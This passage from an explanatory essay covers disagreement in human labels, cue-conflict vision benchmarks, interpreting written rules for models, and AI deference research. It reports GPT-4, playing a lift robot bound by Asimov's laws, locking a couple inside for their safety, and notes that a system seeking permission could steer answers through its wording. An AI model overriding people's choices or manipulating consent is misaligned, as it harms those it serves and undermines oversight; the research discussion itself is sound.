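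Asking people the same question again later would help to separate these explanations. If people share a prior and choose afresh each time, they will repeat their own answers no more often than they agree with each other. For familiar borderline cases such as chess, people repeat their own answers much more often than they agree with each other, but nobody in the experiments with feps answered the same question again on a later day.

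A better test would use new words, so that people could not rely on what they had heard others say. Experimenters could teach people a word using objects that share a shape and a use, then ask whether it applies to objects that have only one of the two. If people from different language communities mostly gave the same answer, and repeated it weeks later, that would be good evidence for a common prior that covers unusual cases. If they agreed only about new objects that had both features, that would suggest their shared biases cover only ordinary instances.

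Studies of children have come close to this test, with mixed results. English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children agreed on how to extend words for complex artifacts but not for simple solid lumps, where shape and material are both plausible guides. The artifacts and lumps were equally new to the children, so agreement evidently depended on whether the clues pointed clearly to one answer.

Xu and Tenenbaum's model also assumes that learners already have the candidate meanings and only need to decide which one a word stands for. Xu and Tenenbaum acknowledge that a new word may sometimes prompt people to form a new concept. A strange case can do the same, as when egg donation made people distinguish a genetic mother from a gestational one. A prior over the meanings people had already considered could not have given a probability to a new one.

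## Human judgments as the standard for learned models

Researchers training a model to recognize fruit usually start with pictures that people have labelled. If three workers out of five call a tomato a fruit, researchers traditionally record "fruit" and discard the other two answers. A model that answers "not fruit" is then marked wrong, even though two of the five workers gave the same answer. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), the assumption of a single true label has long dominated machine learning and its textbooks. In 2022, Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible, meaningful differences between people's labels, as opposed to mistakes.

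### Two ways to match a 60–40 split

Suppose again that 60 per cent of people say that a tomato is a fruit. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time. A model that answers at random, saying "yes" 60 per cent of the time, agrees with a randomly chosen person only 52 per cent of the time, which is also how often two randomly chosen people agree.

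| Measure | Always "yes" | "Yes" at random, 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority's answer | 100% | 60% |
| Agrees with a randomly chosen person | 60% | 52% |
| "No" answers on 1,000 items that divide people 60–40 | 0 | About 400 |

The first model is more accurate, and it is the better choice for a shop that has to list tomatoes on one page of its website. But someone using a model in place of survey respondents needs the second, because the first would make a divided public look unanimous.

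The first model also agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. The size of the majority limits its score. If half the items in a test divide people 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40, a model given only the item can agree with randomly chosen individuals at most 77.5 per cent of the time on average. A model with this seemingly mediocre score gives the majority's answer to every item.

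If a model is also told who is answering, its accuracy is limited by how consistently each person answers. Someone who says "yes" to the same question nine times in ten will give matching answers on two occasions 82 per cent of the time, and a model that always predicts "yes" for her will be right 90 per cent of the time.

A model can also report probabilities instead of choosing an answer. A soft label for the tomato records the shares, 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". In training, a model that gives "yes" a probability of *q* pays an average penalty, called cross-entropy, of

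−(0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)).

The penalty is 1.85 if *q* is 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.67, if *q* is 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the true split. But a soft label, like any single round of answers, does not show whether people have lasting views.

### Datasets that keep every answer

Two older datasets made it practical to train and test models on people's disagreements. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and his colleagues released CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Models that they trained on the share of people choosing each label did better on unfamiliar pictures than models trained on single labels. A year later, Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal released ChaosNLI, which has a hundred labels for each of 4,645 language problems. In most of these, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does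 neither. The best models of the time were almost perfect on problems where people agreed, but barely better than guessing on problems where they disagreed.

When people disagree about a case, a hundred labels show the majority view more reliably than a few. If 60 per cent of people would say "yes", most of a random group of five will say "no" 32 per cent of the time. With a hundred people, this happens only about 2 per cent of the time.

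*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition called Learning with Disagreements, in which fifteen teams built systems to predict people's judgments of sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. In one paraphrase problem, four people rated how similar in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" On a scale from −5 to 5, they answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The average, 1.25, is more than two points from every rating.

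One task was to predict the distribution of answers, and the other was to predict each person's answer. For irony, 506 people had each labelled some of nearly 19,000 exchanges from social media. The best system had an error rate of 29 per cent on individual answers, only slightly better than the 32 per cent from always giving the most common answer. For inference, four people had labelled almost everything, and the best system reduced the error rate from 35 to 12 per cent. It also used explanations the four had written for their labels, which will not be available for a new person.

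The three best systems overall first predicted each person's judgments, then calculated the distribution from those predictions. This is further evidence that much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. But everyone in the final test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well such systems predict the judgments of new people.

### Mistakes and real differences

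People also mislabel because they are careless or misread the instructions, and a model should not learn to imitate those errors. The inference data came from a project by Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues that tried to separate such errors from human label variation. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. They later judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. The researchers treated a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejected it, and as a legitimate answer if she stood by it, however few people shared it.

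For instance, two people thought that "I agree with what you said" follows from "yeah i can believe that", and two thought it does not. Both answers are reasonable, since a person can believe a story without sharing the speaker's opinion.

This method works well for slips, but it may count honest wavering as error, as with the students who changed their answers about olives. In a case study of inference labels, Chew and colleagues found that people also differed persistently in how strictly they judged other people's labels. They argue that when such differences are substantial, it is harder to defend the assumption that there is one correct answer.

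The same problem affects chatbots, which companies train partly on people's choices between two replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that people disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples in two datasets of such choices, and that error alone explained less than a quarter of these disagreements. Yet major public datasets of this kind record either one person's choice or a single consensus.

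### A cat with an elephant's skin

Some researchers test whether a model relies on the same features as people by using cases where those features suggest different answers. The best-known test is from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They showed people 1,280 of these pictures for 0.3 seconds each and asked them to choose from 16 categories. The researchers did not mention shape or texture in the instructions, and they told people that there was no right answer.

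Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose it 22 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue, the figure rose to 81 per cent. Like the toddlers who learned to extend names by shape, the network learned its preference from examples.

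Later models' choices were closer to people's. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models that take both pictures and text. Most chose the shape between 53 and 74 per cent of the time. Changing only the wording of the question could move one model's rate from 49 to 72 per cent.

A model can prefer shape as strongly as people do and still misclassify different pictures. Researchers measure this with error consistency. Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 per cent of pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the pictures. If they actually do so on 84 per cent, their error consistency is

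(0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A score of 0 means they share errors no more often than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they get exactly the same pictures right and wrong. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared both measures.

| Who or what classified the pictures | Shape answers | Error consistency with people |
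|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B, a very large image classifier | 87% | 0.26 |
| Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures | 99% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | 60% | 0.28 |
| The same OpenCLIP model with blurred pictures | 96% | 0.37 |

Imagen preferred shape slightly more than people did, but its errors were quite different from theirs. Wolff and colleagues brought OpenCLIP to the human level of shape preference without retraining it, by blurring the pictures. Blurring removes fine texture, much as the eye does when it has only a fraction of a second to look. Wolff and colleagues also calculated that a model could in principle reach an error consistency of 0.67 with the people in this benchmark, well above the average between people. This is possible for much the same reason as in the tomato example, where always answering "yes"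 matches people better than they match each other.

Newer models often classify images more accurately than people but make different errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had classified for an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made errors as consistent with people's as people's were with each other. Eighty pictures are too few to rank the models precisely, but accuracy was clearly a poor guide to whether a model's errors resembled people's. *LAION-C* (2025) likewise reports that the best models outperformed people on heavily distorted photographs, while error consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4 depending on the model.

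### What the shape score leaves out

The score of 96 per cent is a ratio, so it can hide large differences in how often models recognize the shape or texture at all. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that recognizes the shape in 8 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 2 per cent with one that recognizes them in 80 and 20 per cent respectively. Both get a shape score of 80 per cent.

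The pictures are also often unclear. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. With clearer pictures that showed the two features separately, ResNet-50 relied on them about equally, so its preference for texture may be due in good part to how the original pictures were made. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary models' shape scores about as much as special training did, which suggests that the scores don't measure only how well a model processes shapes.

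Agreement about shape also need not extend to other features. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues created seven new conflicts in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) and tested open-weight models and more than 54,000 people. In one conflict, they printed the name of one object over a picture of another. In a second, they blended the coarse outlines of one picture with the fine detail of another.

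| Answer counted | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object, not the printed word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| The coarse picture, not the fine one | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| The left-hand picture, not the right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

None of the three models closely matched people's responses on all of these. The models' preferences could also depend heavily on the question. Gemma-4-12B chose the printed word 6.6 per cent of the time when asked what best described the picture, and 98.7 per cent of the time when asked about the text. One person in three chose the word without being asked to, so even a model that always matched the majority would miss a large part of how people respond.

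A perfect score on all eight conflicts would still provide little evidence about unforeseen cases. In the original test, nearly everyone gives the same kind of answer, and both candidates are familiar things. Waismann's gigantic cat has a cat's shape and fur, and surrogacy has nothing to do with either feature. People's answers also become a less definite standard as cases get stranger. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when pictures were distorted far from anything familiar, people who misclassified them were much less likely to make the same error as one another.

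### Names for objects that nobody has seen

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, came closer to testing novel cases. They used an image generator to create ninety pictures, thirty of which showed objects unlike anything that exists, and gave each a made-up name. They altered the objects in up to twenty steps, for example by removing a part at each step. Thirty people and five models rated, from 1 to 7, whether an original and an altered version, shown side by side, could have the same name.

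People and models largely agreed about which changes mattered. Both gave lower ratings for extending a name after a change in parts or shape than after a change in texture, and their ratings correlated at between 0.69 and 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of change. But by the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6. The models therefore ranked the cases much as people did, but most gave higher ratings to heavily changed objects. A high correlation can hide this difference, which is what matters when deciding whether an object is still a dax.

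Part of the difference may come from a bias toward agreement in the models. When Tür and colleagues showed one model two completely different objects, it still gave a rating of 6 in 30 per cent of cases. All five models were small or older, so the result may not hold for current ones. Each pair of pictures also had only three human ratings, each given once, which is too few to show whether people had a settled answer for the models to match.

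### Written rules for models

Developers also use written rules to tell models how to behave. In Anthropic's method of "constitutional AI", a model criticizes and compares replies according to a list of principles, and developers use its judgments to help train the final model. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the words in these principles need interpreting, just as "vehicle" does in a park rule. They told GPT-4 to act as a robot operating a lift and to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. When a couple wanted to go out during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

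To measure such differences, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and asked five other models whether replies in 1,000 real conversations complied. At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in over 85 per cent for a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These numbers can make disagreement look more common than it is, because one dissenter in five is enough to break a consensus. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict 13 per cent of the time, about half of the conversations would have at least one dissenter (1 − 0.87<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.50). But to reach 85 per cent, each model would have to depart from it nearly a third of the time, which is a serious disagreement about what the rule requires.

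He and colleagues then took the five most divisive rules and told the models how to interpret them. Some instructions asked for a broad or a narrow reading, and others came from legal rules of thumb. Most instructions reduced disagreement, though how much depended on the rule being interpreted. But broad and narrow readings sometimes produced opposite verdicts on the same reply, so the choice of instruction could determine which verdict the models agreed on.

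This study used only models as interpreters, so it does not show how much people would disagree about the same rules. People do disagree about much simpler rules, such as the restaurant's ban on dogs, and about the wording in Martínez's legal disputes.

### Whether minds settle on the same categories

Some writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, hope that models will learn human concepts without having to copy human labels. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis (2021) is that the world allows compact summaries that carry most of the information relevant at a distance, that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, and that ordinary human concepts are among them.

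Wentworth and David Lorell later described such a summary mathematically. For example, someone can work out the temperature of a box of gas at equilibrium from either half of the box, and once she knows it, she learns almost nothing more about one half by examining the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two observers make the same predictions, and one of them uses a summary with both of these properties, the other can recover it from any summary that makes the parts independent in this way. The concept "cat" may be similar. One can learn what cats are generally like from any large group of them, and someone who already knows this learns little about one cat by examining another.

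This could explain why the judgments of people and models match so readily for ordinary cats. It is less promising as an explanation of what should happen when features that always occurred together no longer do. Before egg donation, every observer could have learned the same summary of motherhood without learning whether providing the egg or carrying the pregnancy made someone a mother. There can also be several good summaries at once, as there were when astronomers voted on Pluto's status.

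A few of the newest vision models make the same errors as people, as one might expect if minds converge, but most models that outperform people do not.

### Extending concepts on purpose

Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded the company Aligned AI, expects that concepts a system learns in one setting will break down in a new one, where the features that defined them no longer occur together. He calls this "model splintering". Armstrong argues that the system should notice when this happens, work out the different ways it could extend the concept, and choose among them as people would want. He calls this "concept extrapolation".

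His company built a test in which the training pictures show smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unhappy faces with the word "sad", so a classifier could learn to read either the expression or the word. Unlabelled pictures then combine smiles with "sad" and frowns with "happy". A successful system finds both rules, and a person can show which one she meant by labelling a single mixed picture.

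The test is easy because she already knew that she meant the expression. A Californian judge in 1990 could have listed both ways of extending "mother" without a machine, but lacked a reason to prefer one. The system also needs examples that have one feature without the other, and before egg donation there were none for "mother". Armstrong's proposal is therefore most useful for the many cases where people have an answer that the training examples failed to convey. It can also detect cases where people have no answer, provided that the system reports the choice instead of making it without telling them.

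### Procedures and deference

If no answer exists yet, a developer can specify a procedure for reaching one. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which a powerful AI would be guided by what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer together, and would act only where their wishes converged. One objection is that the result may depend on the order in which people learn things, as it did for Wilson's islanders when they classified the aeroplane. If so, the proposal needs a further rule to choose among the possible orders. It also gives no guidance on questions where well-informed people would still disagree.

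In one exercise, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for one of Anthropic's models. Their proposals included accepting people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, but also not training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers had to filter and rewrite the submissions. Such a procedure can give a rule legitimacy, but the rule's words will still need interpreting in unforeseen cases.

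Other researchers propose that the system defer to people as cases come up. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell showed that a machine that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let her stop it. Suppose that, as far as the machine can tell, an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to her. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average. If she knows the action's value and can veto it, asking is worth 5 on average, because she will allow the action only if it is worth 10.

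The benefit depends on how reliable her answer is. If she judges correctly only 60 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 1, and if she answers at random, it is worth nothing. The calculation also assumes that the action already has a value to her, which her answer reveals. When someone has no settled view about a new case, her answer may instead depend on how the machine describes it. A system that asks her can then obtain almost any permission through its choice of words, unless somebody else decides the wording.
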